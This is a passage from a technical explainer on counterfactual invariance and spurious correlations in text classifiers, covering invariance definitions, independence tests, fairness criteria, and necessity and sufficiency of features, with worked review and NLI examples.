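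A better formula for Bias@C would not solve these problems. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* calls a measure oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the true label, the group and the prediction. Bias@C is oblivious because computing it takes only a table of the label, whether the concept is present, and the predicted probability. A classifier that uses food and one that responds to emphasis can produce the same table, in which case every oblivious measure gives them the same value.

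Ravuru and Srivastava use this kind of comparison only as a first screen. For a feature associated with the label "contradiction", they take sentence pairs that have the feature but a different true label, and check whether the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often than when the feature is absent. They accept that a difference may reflect something else about the texts, so they then use the editing test described earlier.

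## Counterfactual invariance

A classifier that relies on mentions of food may have the same Bias@C as one that responds to emphasis, but the two differ in what they would have predicted if the same review had not mentioned food. Counterfactual invariance requires that prediction to match the one for the original review.

### The definition

Veitch and colleagues call a classifier $f$ counterfactually invariant to a concept $Z$ if

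$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all values } z, z' \text{ of } Z$$

As before, $X(z)$ is the text we would have seen with the concept set to $z$ and all else fixed. A mention of food is either present or absent, so the condition is $f(X(1)) = f(X(0))$. "Almost everywhere" means that any exceptions have total probability zero.

The condition applies to every text separately. If the classifier gives the Thai steak review a 0.30 probability of "positive", it must also give 0.30 to the review's counterpart without food. The condition does not depend on the true label, so a classifier that gives every review a probability of 0.5 is invariant to everything. Invariance, like a low Bias@C, is therefore useful only if the classifier is also accurate.

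Veitch and colleagues also prove that a classifier is invariant exactly when its predictions depend only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that the concept does not influence. In the toy grammar of pizza and sushi, any classifier that uses only the linking phrase and the adjective is therefore invariant to the dish.

### Equal distributions, opposite predictions

A weaker definition compares distributions of predictions instead of individual ones. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, take all the cases that share some observed features $W$. They require the predictions for these cases to have the same distribution whichever value the concept takes. For a classifier, this amounts to

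$$P(f(X(z)) = y \mid W = w) = P(f(X(z')) = y \mid W = w)$$

for every possible prediction $y$.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how much the two definitions can differ. In one example, $Z$ and $U$ are tosses of two fair coins, and the prediction is their exclusive or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

| | Prediction if $Z = 0$ | Prediction if $Z = 1$ |
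|---|---|---|
| $U = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $U = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

The classifier predicts 1 for half of the texts without the concept and half of the texts with it, so the two distributions of predictions are the same, but changing the concept in any text reverses its prediction.

For reviews, $U$ could be the kind of business. In an extreme form of the earlier example, a classifier labels a restaurant review positive if it mentions food and negative if it does not, and does the opposite with airline reviews. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the classifier satisfies the distributional definition, even though adding or removing the mention of food always flips the label.

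The dependence becomes visible if $W$ includes the kind of business, because setting the concept to "food" changes all the restaurant predictions from negative to positive. The strength of the distributional definition therefore depends on what the analyst includes in $W$. Fawkes and Evans prove that it becomes as strong as the individual definition once $W$ includes the prediction itself. Among texts whose actual prediction is 1, the prediction under the concept's actual value is 1 with certainty, so the definition requires it to be 1 with certainty under any other value.

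### What invariance implies for observable data

Nobody can observe both $X(0)$ and $X(1)$, but Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested with labelled texts. The conditions follow because an invariant classifier uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$, and the causal graph determines how that part of the text is related to the concept in ordinary data.

| Task | Source of the correlation between concept and label | Every invariant classifier satisfies |
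|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal | Confounding, no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal | Selection, no confounding, and a purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The condition $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ means that among texts with the same true label, predictions have the same distribution with and without the concept. The condition $f(X) \perp Z$ requires this for all texts taken together.

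In an anti-causal task, such as predicting a verdict the reviewer already had in mind, food and the rest of the wording are related only through the verdict. Food is associated with a favourable verdict, and the verdict shapes the wording. Among reviews with the same verdict, this relationship disappears, so the comparison has to hold the label fixed.

Confounding in a causal task has a different effect, because the text and the common cause both influence the label. Suppose readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book, and not otherwise. Of 1,000 reviews, half are about books and half about clothes, and half of each are detailed. The concept is favourable sentiment, which is present in 80% of the book reviews and 20% of the clothes reviews, whatever their level of detail. Suppose the wording does not reveal the product. The invented counts are as follows.

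| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, helpful | 250 | 250 |
| Brief, helpful | 200 | 50 |
| Brief, not helpful | 50 | 200 |

A classifier that uses only a review's level of detail is invariant to sentiment. Its best predicted probability of "helpful" is 1 for detailed reviews and 0.5 for brief ones. These predictions average 0.75 for both favourable and unfavourable reviews, as the condition $f(X) \perp Z$ requires. Among the helpful reviews, however, the average is 0.78 for favourable reviews and 0.92 for unfavourable ones. The averages differ because most unfavourable reviews are about clothes and are voted helpful only if they are detailed, whereas many favourable reviews are voted helpful just because they are about books.

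With selection, the comparison must again hold the label fixed. Suppose that half of all reviews are helpful, that helpful reviews tend to be detailed, and that sentiment is unrelated to both. A data collector keeps every review that is favourable and helpful, and every review that is neither, but only a quarter of the rest. In the resulting data, 80% of the favourable reviews are helpful, compared with 20% of the unfavourable ones. A classifier that uses only detail will therefore score the favourable reviews higher on average. Among the helpful reviews, though, the collector kept or dropped texts by sentiment alone, so the favourable ones are no more detailed than the unfavourable ones.

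This argument fails if the association is not purely spurious. Suppose enthusiasm makes reviews livelier, and livelier reviews get more helpful votes. An unfavourable review that readers found helpful is then more likely to have got its votes for being detailed. Helpful favourable and unfavourable reviews would therefore differ in detail even if the collector kept every review.

A useful classifier can rarely satisfy both conditions. Let $a$ be the average prediction for texts with a positive label and $b$ the average for texts with a negative label, and suppose neither average depends on whether the concept is present. If a share $\mu$ of a group's texts is positive, the group's average prediction is $\mu a + (1-\mu) b$. Groups with different values of $\mu$ can have the same average only if $a = b$, which means the average prediction is no higher for positive texts than for negative ones.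 An analyst who mistakes the causal direction or the source of the correlation may therefore reject an invariant classifier.

### How the two criteria are related

In the anti-causal case, counterfactual invariance implies the equal-average criterion. If the predictions for each true label have the same distribution with and without the concept, they also have the same average, and Bias@C is zero. None of these implications holds in reverse.

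In a causal task with confounding, an invariant classifier can violate the equal-average criterion. Changing the sentiment of a review would never change the prediction of the classifier that uses only detail. But this classifier has a gap of −13.9 points among the helpful reviews and no gap among the others, so its Bias@C for favourable sentiment is −13.9. That is larger in absolute value than any score DistilBERT had after training on the original data in Zhou, Xu and colleagues' experiments.

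The earlier classifier that responds only to emphasis seems to contradict the anti-causal case, since its Bias@C for food is 10. Whether it is counterfactually invariant depends on why the food reviews are more emphatic. If eating a meal makes people write more emphatically, the same customer would have written more mildly about something else, and the classifier would have made a different prediction. In that case it is not invariant, but deleting the food words would not show this.

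Perhaps, instead, people who gush about everything also like to write about meals. The classifier is then invariant, but the theorem does not apply, because the causal graph assumes that, for a given verdict, nothing connects the concept with the part of the text it does not influence. Here, the customer's temperament connects them.

Veitch and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their paper. If the wording in the helpfulness example does reveal the product, a classifier that uses both product and detail can predict every vote correctly. It is still invariant, since changing the sentiment alters neither the product nor the level of detail. But its average prediction is 0.9 for favourable reviews and 0.6 for unfavourable ones, so it fails the test $f(X) \perp Z$. It passes the equal-average criterion, because a perfect classifier always does. Enforcing $f(X) \perp Z$ here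 would require discarding useful information about the product.

The inference from invariance to equal averages therefore depends on the causal graph being correct. For sentiment, even the direction of the arrow between text and label is disputed, so a nonzero Bias@C doesn't by itself rule out invariance.

### The same conditions in fairness research

Fairness researchers had already defined a similar requirement for decisions about people. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) requires that a prediction about a person stay the same if the person had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Fawkes and Evans prove that this definition is equivalent to counterfactual invariance, although *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) calls invariance slightly stronger. Fairness research also has names for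 the observable conditions.

| Condition | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|
| $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ | Counterfactual fairness |
| $f(X) \perp Z$ | Demographic parity |
| $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Equalized odds |
| $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$ | Calibration |

Demographic parity means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in some tasks and equalized odds in others. People who disagree about which of the two to require may therefore be disagreeing partly about how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic notion, but they leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

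In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) add calibration to the correspondence. They claim that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to one group condition in each of three situations and doesn't just imply it, so passing the test for that condition would establish counterfactual fairness.

The situations differ in how group and label came to be correlated. With measurement error, the group affects the recorded label but not the true one, and the matching condition is demographic parity. For example, the police may be more likely to record a crime if the offender is of a certain race. With selection on the label, the matching condition is equalized odds. A dataset might contain only patients who had lab work done, when both illness and social status make lab work more likely. With selection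 on the predictors, as when a bank has data only on customers with certain financial records and from certain groups, the matching condition is calibration.

Anthis and Veitch checked this with a dataset on people's incomes, adding an artificial group and each of the three biases in turn. They built a counterfactually fair predictor by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for each person as a member of each group. The table gives the remaining difference between the groups on each measure.

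| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, the difference is close to zero only for the matching condition. This confirms that a fair predictor passes the right test. It is not evidence that a predictor that passes is fair, because every predictor in the table is fair by construction.

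The converse assumes that the association is purely spurious and that the causal graph is faithful. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so, never because separate effects cancel exactly. The classifier that treats restaurants and airlines in opposite ways violates faithfulness.

Exact cancellation may be an unlikely coincidence in nature, but training can encourage it in a classifier. If a developer penalises every departure from independence, the classifier can avoid the penalty by ignoring the concept or by balancing one effect against another. Balancing is easier when the concept helps predict the label. The equivalence is therefore least reliable for classifiers trained to pass the independence test.

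### Can an independence test establish invariance?

Veitch and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The conditions concern distributions, whereas invariance concerns individual texts. Independence also does not prove that there is no effect, because a common cause missing from the graph may hide it. Papers that use the conditions in training often repeat this caution, including Wang and colleagues' work on reward models and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which treats the source of a text, such as the hospital that a clinical note comes from, as the concept.

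Fawkes and Evans ask how much a passed test tells us about individual predictions. Their example has only a binary concept $Z$ and a binary outcome, here the classifier's label, with no confounding. Each review must then be one of four types, according to how its label would respond to the concept:

- always negative
- always positive
- positive with food and negative without
- negative with food and positive without

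Suppose the classifier labels a share $p$ of the reviews negative, both with and without food, so that it passes the independence test. Let $\lambda$ be the share of reviews that are always negative. Reviews without food are labelled negative if they belong to the first type or the third, so the third type must have share $p - \lambda$. The same reasoning for reviews with food gives the fourth type the share $p - \lambda$ as well. What remains, $1 - 2p + \lambda$, is always positive. The share of reviews whose label would stay the same is the sum of the two constant types:

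$$P(f(X(0)) = f(X(1))) = 1 - 2p + 2\lambda$$

The data determine $p$ but not $\lambda$. When $p = 0.5$, $\lambda$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the share of stable labels can be anything from 0 to 100%.

| $\lambda$ | Always negative | Always positive | Positive only with food | Positive only without food | Same label either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
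| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three rows produce identical observable data. The top row repeats the exclusive-or example. Adding more variables does not help in general. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions implies any lower limit on how often individual predictions agree.

When one label is rare, the observed frequencies can still give a lower bound on $\lambda$. Since no share can be negative, $\lambda$ must be at least $2p - 1$. If the classifier labels 90% of the texts negative both with and without the concept, at least 80% of the labels must be stable. This is not very reassuring, because all of the guaranteed agreement is on texts with the common label, and every flag from a filter that flags 10% of comments could still depend on the concept.

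Fawkes and Evans also prove that among the discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example with $p = 0.5$, only one point on the line from 0 to 0.5 gives full agreement, and a point chosen at random would almost certainly miss it. This result is weaker evidence against invariance than it sounds, because writers and classifiers are not drawn at random from the possible models. A developer who removes a feature from the classifier's input makes one exact value much more likely than its neighbours.

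A dispute in fairness research concerned the same gap. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejected this claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and gave a counterexample with continuous scores.

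For text, let $X$ be a single number that measures how enthusiastic a review is, with value $X_0$ if the customer writes without food and $X_1$ if the customer writes with it. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is $\rho$. The classifier scores each review relative to others of its kind:

$$f = \frac{X - \mu_Z}{\sigma_Z}$$

where $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z$ are the mean and standard deviation of enthusiasm among reviews with the same value of the concept. These scores have the same distribution with and without food, so the classifier passes the test for demographic parity whatever $\rho$ is.

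Suppose a review that doesn't mention food scores 1.5. If $\rho = 1$, the same customer's review would also have scored 1.5 had it mentioned food. If $\rho = 0.5$, its score would have averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If $\rho = 0$, the two scores would have been independent. The classifier is invariant only if $\rho = 1$, and no data can show which value is right, because nobody sees both versions of the same review. Even a randomised experiment that told some customers to mention food and others not to would reveal only the distribution of scores in each group. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as that food shifts everyone's enthusiasm by the same amount.

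### Theory that tries to close the gap

Fawkes and Evans show that independence implies the weaker, distributional kind of invariance when $W$ is a valid adjustment set, meaning a set of measured variables that, when held fixed, removes all non-causal association between concept and prediction. *DISCO* (2025) similarly proves that, under its assumed causal model, independence given the label implies that certain counterfactual effects, defined as differences in probability, are zero. Neither result rules out a classifier that reverses every prediction when the concept changes but leaves the probabilities equal.

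Quinzan and colleagues give a graphical condition under which independence guarantees distributional invariance even when $W$ includes the classifier's own inputs. The condition requires an injective relation between the unobserved influences and the observed features, so that a person's features and group together determine the value of everything unobserved. In Silva's example, an assumption of this kind takes the place of the unknown $\rho$. Quinzan and colleagues call the assumption strong and untestable, but point out that any method for guaranteeing invariance from observational data needs a comparable one. To apply their condition to the text graphs of Veitch and colleagues, they must also assume that concept and label have no common cause, which excludes the helpfulness example.

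*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates a causal model into a part that experiments can usually test and a counterfactual part that the analyst has to choose. In the enthusiasm example, the means and standard deviations are in the testable part, and the analyst chooses $\rho$. An analyst could then report whether a classifier is invariant under each of several choices, instead of leaving one choice implicit in an equation.

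*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, ordinary data plus data from two suitable further environments determine the answer to every counterfactual question. Any two models that fit all three datasets can differ only in how they represent each hidden source of variation, which does not affect the counterfactuals. This result is compatible with Fawkes and Evans because the proof restricts the class of models and uses extra data. It is hard to apply to reviews, however, because the proof assumes that the causal variables are measured separately, whereas the words of a review mix topic, tone and detail.

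### If the concept affects everything in a text

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by the concept. If the concept affects every variable, an invariant classifier must therefore give every text the same prediction.

This could easily happen with natural text. A customer who writes about the waiter instead of the steak may choose different adjectives, make the review shorter and complain about different things. If every measurable property of the review depends to some extent on whether it mentions food, then $X_Z^{\perp}$ is empty and exact invariance is useless.

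"Almost all" allows exceptions, and Fawkes and Evans give one. Let $N$ be 0 or 1 at random, and let $X = N$ without the concept and $X = N + 2$ with it. The concept adds 2 to $X$, which never changes whether $X$ is odd, so a function that depends only on whether $X$ is odd is invariant.

Such exceptions have measure zero among all models, but edited text often has this form by design. In the toy grammar, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" changes the sentence but leaves the adjective unchanged. A useful invariant classifier can exist if an analyst defines the counterfactual text as the original with one phrase replaced, because much of the text is unaffected, but perhaps not if the counterfactual text is what the customer would actually have written.

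The theorem also applies only to exact equality. It does not rule out a classifier whose predictions would change by at most one percentage point, which would be good enough for most purposes. Approximate invariance, measured by how much the predictions still change, is the more sensible goal.

### Refuting invariance and querying the classifier

Although passing the independence tests reveals little about individual texts, failing them can still refute invariance, as Fawkes and Evans accept. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) uses a group statistic in the same way. If nothing confounds the relation between group and decision, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so evidence against parity is evidence against counterfactual fairness. For text classifiers, a clear difference between the predictions for food reviews and other reviews with the same label means that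 either the classifier is not invariant or the causal graph is wrong. The example with emphasis shows that the graph can be wrong, so a failed test is a reason to investigate further.

A better reply is that classifiers are programs, so anyone with access to one can run it on a second text. In the examples of Fawkes and Evans, each case's outcome is observed under only one value of the concept, as with a patient who took a drug. With a classifier, the predictions for a review and for an edited version that doesn't mention food are both observable, so no assumption about $\lambda$ is necessary.

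Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, tested this approach on classifiers of medical images. They trained a generative model to redraw an image as if the patient had a different race or sex, ran the classifier on both versions and compared the predictions statistically. On artificial data, the test detected 96.1% of the biased classifiers but raised a false alarm for 22.0% of the fair ones. On two collections of chest X-rays, it detected strong bias about 96% of the time and raised false alarms for about 15% of the least biased classifiers. These results show that querying can work when the edits are good, but they do not carry over directly to text, where the edits raise different difficulties.

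The choice of statistic matters too. For binary outputs, Ma and colleagues use a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero. Ravuru and Srivastava use the same test for text classifiers, and count a feature as a shortcut only if removing it lowers the average probability of the suspect label by more than a set amount. Both tests would pass the classifier that treats restaurants and airlines in opposite ways, because its changes average zero. Testing invariance as defined requires measuring the size of each change regardless of direction. Veitch and colleagues did this in their experiments by measuring the average absolute change in the predicted probability and how often the label flipped.

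In Silva's example, an analyst can query the classifier to find out exactly how it responds to any two texts, but nobody can find out which second text the customer would have written. Anthis and Veitch raise the same problem for people, since it is unclear whether the counterfactual version of a Black defendant has white parents, white grandparents, a different neighbourhood or a different education.

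For a classifier, this uncertainty is less of a problem. A developer may not care what a particular customer would have written and only want the prediction to stay the same when someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". That requirement is fully testable, but it covers only the edits the developer thinks of and can make.

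## When a prediction should change with the concept

The case for making a classifier invariant to a concept such as food rests on two premises:

1. The concept does not bear on the label.
2. Its correlation with the label may change when people use the classifier on new data.

An invariant classifier seems the safer choice if both premises are true, because it then ignores only information that could mislead it later. But the first premise is false for many concepts that researchers call spurious. Even when both are true, invariance protects only against certain changes in the data.

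### Which changes invariance protects against

The second premise is often realistic. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict helpfulness votes, and its accuracy fell below chance when they reversed the correlation between votes and star ratings. They also proved two theorems about how invariant classifiers perform after such a change.

The theorems cover shifts that alter only the non-causal link between concept and label. For example, a website may start to sell more books, or a data collector may adopt a different rule about which films to include. The causal relationships and the overall share of each label must stay the same. By the first theorem, the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data also has the lowest average loss of all invariant classifiers after any such shift.

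For anti-causal tasks, the best invariant classifier predicts the probability of the label given $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that the concept does not influence. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how people who reach each verdict write that part of the text and on how common each verdict is. The permitted shifts change neither, so the prediction remains correct.

A classifier's predicted probability that a review is favourable does not remain correct if the share of favourable reviews changes. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. A review containing the phrase then has a 0.80 probability of being favourable if half of all reviews are favourable, but a 0.50 probability if a fifth of them are.

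Causal tasks need further conditions. The association must be purely spurious, and it must come from selection alone or from confounding alone. With confounding, the common cause may change how likely a review is to be voted helpful, but it must not change what the text contributes. This condition fails if people who read book reviews vote for the detailed ones and people who read clothes reviews vote for the brief ones. Suppose half the reviews of each kind are detailed, and 80% of the training reviews are about books. A classifier that labels detailed reviews helpful and brief ones unhelpful is invariant to sentiment and is right 80% of the time. On a website where 20% of the reviews are about books, it is right only 20% of the time, although half of all reviews are still helpful.

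The first theorem compares invariant classifiers only with one another, while the second compares them with all classifiers. The second theorem judges each classifier by its highest loss under any permitted shift. By this standard, the best invariant classifier is the best of all classifiers, provided that the conditions of the first theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of the concept occurs with more than one label. This is because a classifier that does better by using food as a cue when food goes with praise must do worse when food goes with complaints, and some permitted shift makes complaints involving food common.

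The last condition fails in the biased training sets of Zhou, Xu and colleagues, where every Yelp review that mentions food is positive. The argument still holds for the full collection, which includes the food complaints they deleted.

The worst case may also be unlikely. In the earlier example, the lukewarm complaint had a 0.73 probability of being positive if it mentioned food, 0.14 if it did not, and 0.40 ignoring whether it mentioned food. The table gives the average squared error of the predictions for reviews with this content.

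| Classifier | Same correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores food | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Uses food | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Ignoring food lowers accuracy by 0.08 while the correlation lasts and raises it by 0.26 if the correlation reverses. If these are the only two possibilities, invariance improves accuracy on average when the chance of a reversal is above about 25%. A developer who is confident that the correlation will last has no accuracy-related reason to stop using it.

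### What invariance costs

The cost of 0.08 follows from a general rule. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the best predictions for the versions of a text with and without the concept, and let $\pi$ be the share of such texts that contain it. The best invariant prediction is the weighted average of the two, and it adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)(p_1 - p_0)^2$$

to the squared error. For the lukewarm complaint, $\pi$ is 0.44, the weighted average is 0.40 and the added error is 0.08.

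Research on fairness has reached similar conclusions. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the unavoidable loss from requiring fairness depends mainly on how strongly the label depends on the protected attribute. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that the loss is no larger than a measure of how unfair the best unconstrained predictor is. Requiring invariance therefore adds little loss when the best unconstrained classifier would hardly have used the concept.

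Losing information matters most when it would have stayed useful. Veitch and colleagues construct a case in which it always does. In a version about reviews, the only informative word is "delicious", and customers write it if and only if they are pleased and the review is about food. If a favourable food review is changed to be about something else, the word disappears too. An invariant classifier must therefore give every review the same prediction, with or without "delicious". If half the reviews are favourable, it is right half the time. A second classifier labels a review positive if it contains the word and negative otherwise.

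| Favourable reviews that mention food | Invariant classifier | Classifier that uses "delicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |

The second classifier never does worse than the first, no matter how the correlation between food and praise changes. The association is not purely spurious, because the word reveals the verdict even when we already know the review is about food.

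This example is extreme, since pleased customers who write about something else use other words of praise. A classifier can be both invariant and accurate if it learns that "charming" in a remark about the staff is as good a sign of a pleased customer as "delicious" in a remark about the soup. Invariance reduces accuracy when one version of the text contains much less evidence of the verdict than the other.

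### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues reject the first premise for many of the features that researchers have studied, including negation and word overlap in language inference. They use two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature that is either present or absent, let $Y(1)$ be the correct label of the text with the feature and $Y(0)$ the correct label without it, when the other words stay the same. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) for a label $y$ are then

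$$\text{PN} = P(Y(0) \neq y \mid \text{feature present},\ Y = y)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(Y(1) = y \mid \text{feature absent},\ Y \neq y)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if someone removed the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature. A film director's name has a low PN and PS for sentiment, since adding or removing it doesn't change the sentiment. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has a high PS for the positive label.

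Negation often has a high PN for the label "contradiction". In the earlier example, deleting "not" from "The differential will not grow" removes the contradiction with the premise. But adding "not" often doesn't create one. If the premise says only that a man is asleep, neither "The man is tall" nor "The man is not tall" contradicts it.

Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelling the results themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The exact values are uncertain with so few examples, but PN is clearly lower for punctuation than for the other two features.

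Invariance to deleting the negation would therefore be a mistake. If PN is 0.8, the deletion changes the correct label in 80% of the contradictions that contain a negation. A classifier that gives the original and edited versions the same label gets at least one of them wrong whenever the correct label changes, so its accuracy across all the original and edited versions cannot exceed 60%.

PS does not quite capture the fault described earlier, treating negation as decisive whatever the other words are. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, negating a positive sentence always makes it negative, so negation has a PS of 1 for the negative label. Yet half of the negated sentences are positive, because negation also turns negative sentences such as "the pizza was disappointing" positive, and PS leaves those out.

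Global sufficiency is a stricter notion that requires the label to be present whenever the concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) applied it to classifiers of abusive language, with negative emotion words about a protected group as the concept. Such words are relevant to abuse, but people also use them when condemning abuse or describing their own experience of discrimination.

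They tested three classifiers on 140 hateful sentences that call a group disgusting or vile and 140 harmless ones such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting". Their score is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy averaged over all decision thresholds from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, this works out as

$$\text{score} = 0.5 - \frac{m_h - m_n}{2}$$

where $m_h$ and $m_n$ are the average predicted probabilities of abuse for the hateful and the harmless sentences. The scores were 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50. The best classifier thus gave hateful sentences a probability only 20 points higher on average, and the worst made no difference between the two kinds. Invariance to negative emotion would not be the right remedy, because the hateful sentences are hateful partly because of these words.

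### What happens when researchers remove the feature

Joshi and colleagues also tested how a classifier's accuracy changes when it can no longer represent a feature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on inference examples in which the feature had no correlation with the label, then repeatedly deleted the directions in the model's internal vectors from which a simple classifier could read the feature. Removing a planted "!!", which has no bearing on the label, hardly affected accuracy. When they removed word overlap, accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply after about 300 rounds, when most of the feature was gone. When they removed negation, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly. The small effect of removing "!!" suggests that the deletion method itself did not cause these drops.

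Balancing the training data is a milder intervention, but it does not make a model perform equally well with and without a necessary feature. Models trained only on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap was uncorrelated with the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. A model may need to know that "whole week" means "entire week" for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one. The same comparison for "!!" showed no large difference in performance.

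It is also hard to test whether a classifier treats a necessary feature as sufficient. Removing the feature shows only whether the prediction depends on it, so researchers have to keep the feature and change the rest of the text, which can affect the prediction for other reasons. RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 93.6% of the pairs with high word overlap but no entailment in MultiNLI, the dataset it was trained on, but only 56.2% of such pairs in McCoy and colleagues' test set. Part of that gap may come from constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive.

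### Deleting a word or rewriting the sentence

Veitch and colleagues seem to take a different view of negation. They treated it as the concept $Z$ in MultiNLI and penalized BERT during training when its predictions depended on negation among examples with the same true label. Worst-group accuracy rose considerably, and overall accuracy fell only slightly.

The counterfactual texts in the two papers differ. In the anti-causal graph that Veitch and colleagues use for this task, the label comes first, because crowd workers wrote text to fit an assigned label, such as contradiction. The counterfactual text is what the same worker would have written to contradict the premise without using "not", perhaps "The differential will shrink". The correct label stays the same, so the prediction should too. Joshi and colleagues instead delete "not" and keep the other words, which changes the correct label.

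The penalty also requires less than keeping predictions unchanged after deletion. A classifier that labels every pair correctly satisfies it perfectly, however much it uses negation, because its predictions never vary among examples with the same true label. The experiment therefore does not show that classifiers should ignore negation. Two ways of removing the same concept can affect the correct label differently, so knowing the concept is not enough to decide whether a prediction should change.

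### Sentiment words

A sentiment classifier should use words such as "excellent", but the average effect of such a word can be misleadingly small. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimated these effects in Kindle book reviews. On average, a positive word raised the probability of a positive label by 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative sentiment words, but by only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones. If a sentence already calls a film marvelous, adding "excellent" changes the probability little. A method that discards words with small average effects might therefore discard "excellent".

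They use necessity and sufficiency instead. To estimate these from observed data, Cheng and colleagues assume that a given word can push the label in only one direction, and that whether the word occurs is otherwise unrelated to the label once the rest of the sentence is known. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of a positive label with and without the word, given the rest of the sentence. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

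$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

The table applies them to two invented sentences.

| Rest of the sentence | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

In the enthusiastic sentence, PN is as small as the effect, but "excellent" stays on the list of relevant words because its PS is still high.

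Cheng and colleagues ranked words by a combination of the two measures and trained classifiers to rely on the highest-ranked ones. They tried three models on six pairs of datasets, training on one dataset in each pair and testing on the other. Accuracy was about 2 points higher on average than with ordinary training. This gain is weaker evidence for PN and PS in particular, because methods based on average effects often came close and did better in four of the 18 comparisons. They acknowledge that negation also violates the assumption of a single direction, since "not excellent" is not praise.

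### Swapping one group for another

In hate speech detection, the correct label depends partly on whether a text mentions a protected group, but often not on which group it mentions. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I hate women". The word "women" should be necessary but not sufficient for the hate speech label. It should be necessary because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech.

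A group's name has high necessity if replacing it usually changes a classifier's prediction, and high sufficiency if the prediction usually stays the same when the name is kept and other words change. A study of six BERT classifiers measured both in the classifiers' predictions, rather than in the correct labels, by having a language model rewrite parts of hateful sentences. In one classifier, sufficiency was 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women". The same classifier flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims as hateful, compared with 2% of those about women.

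Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, require predictions to stay nearly the same when one identity term replaces another. They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. For one version, they replaced every identity term on a training list with the same placeholder. For another, they penalized differences between the predictions for a comment and a copy with a different identity term. The table gives the predicted probability that each sentence is toxic.

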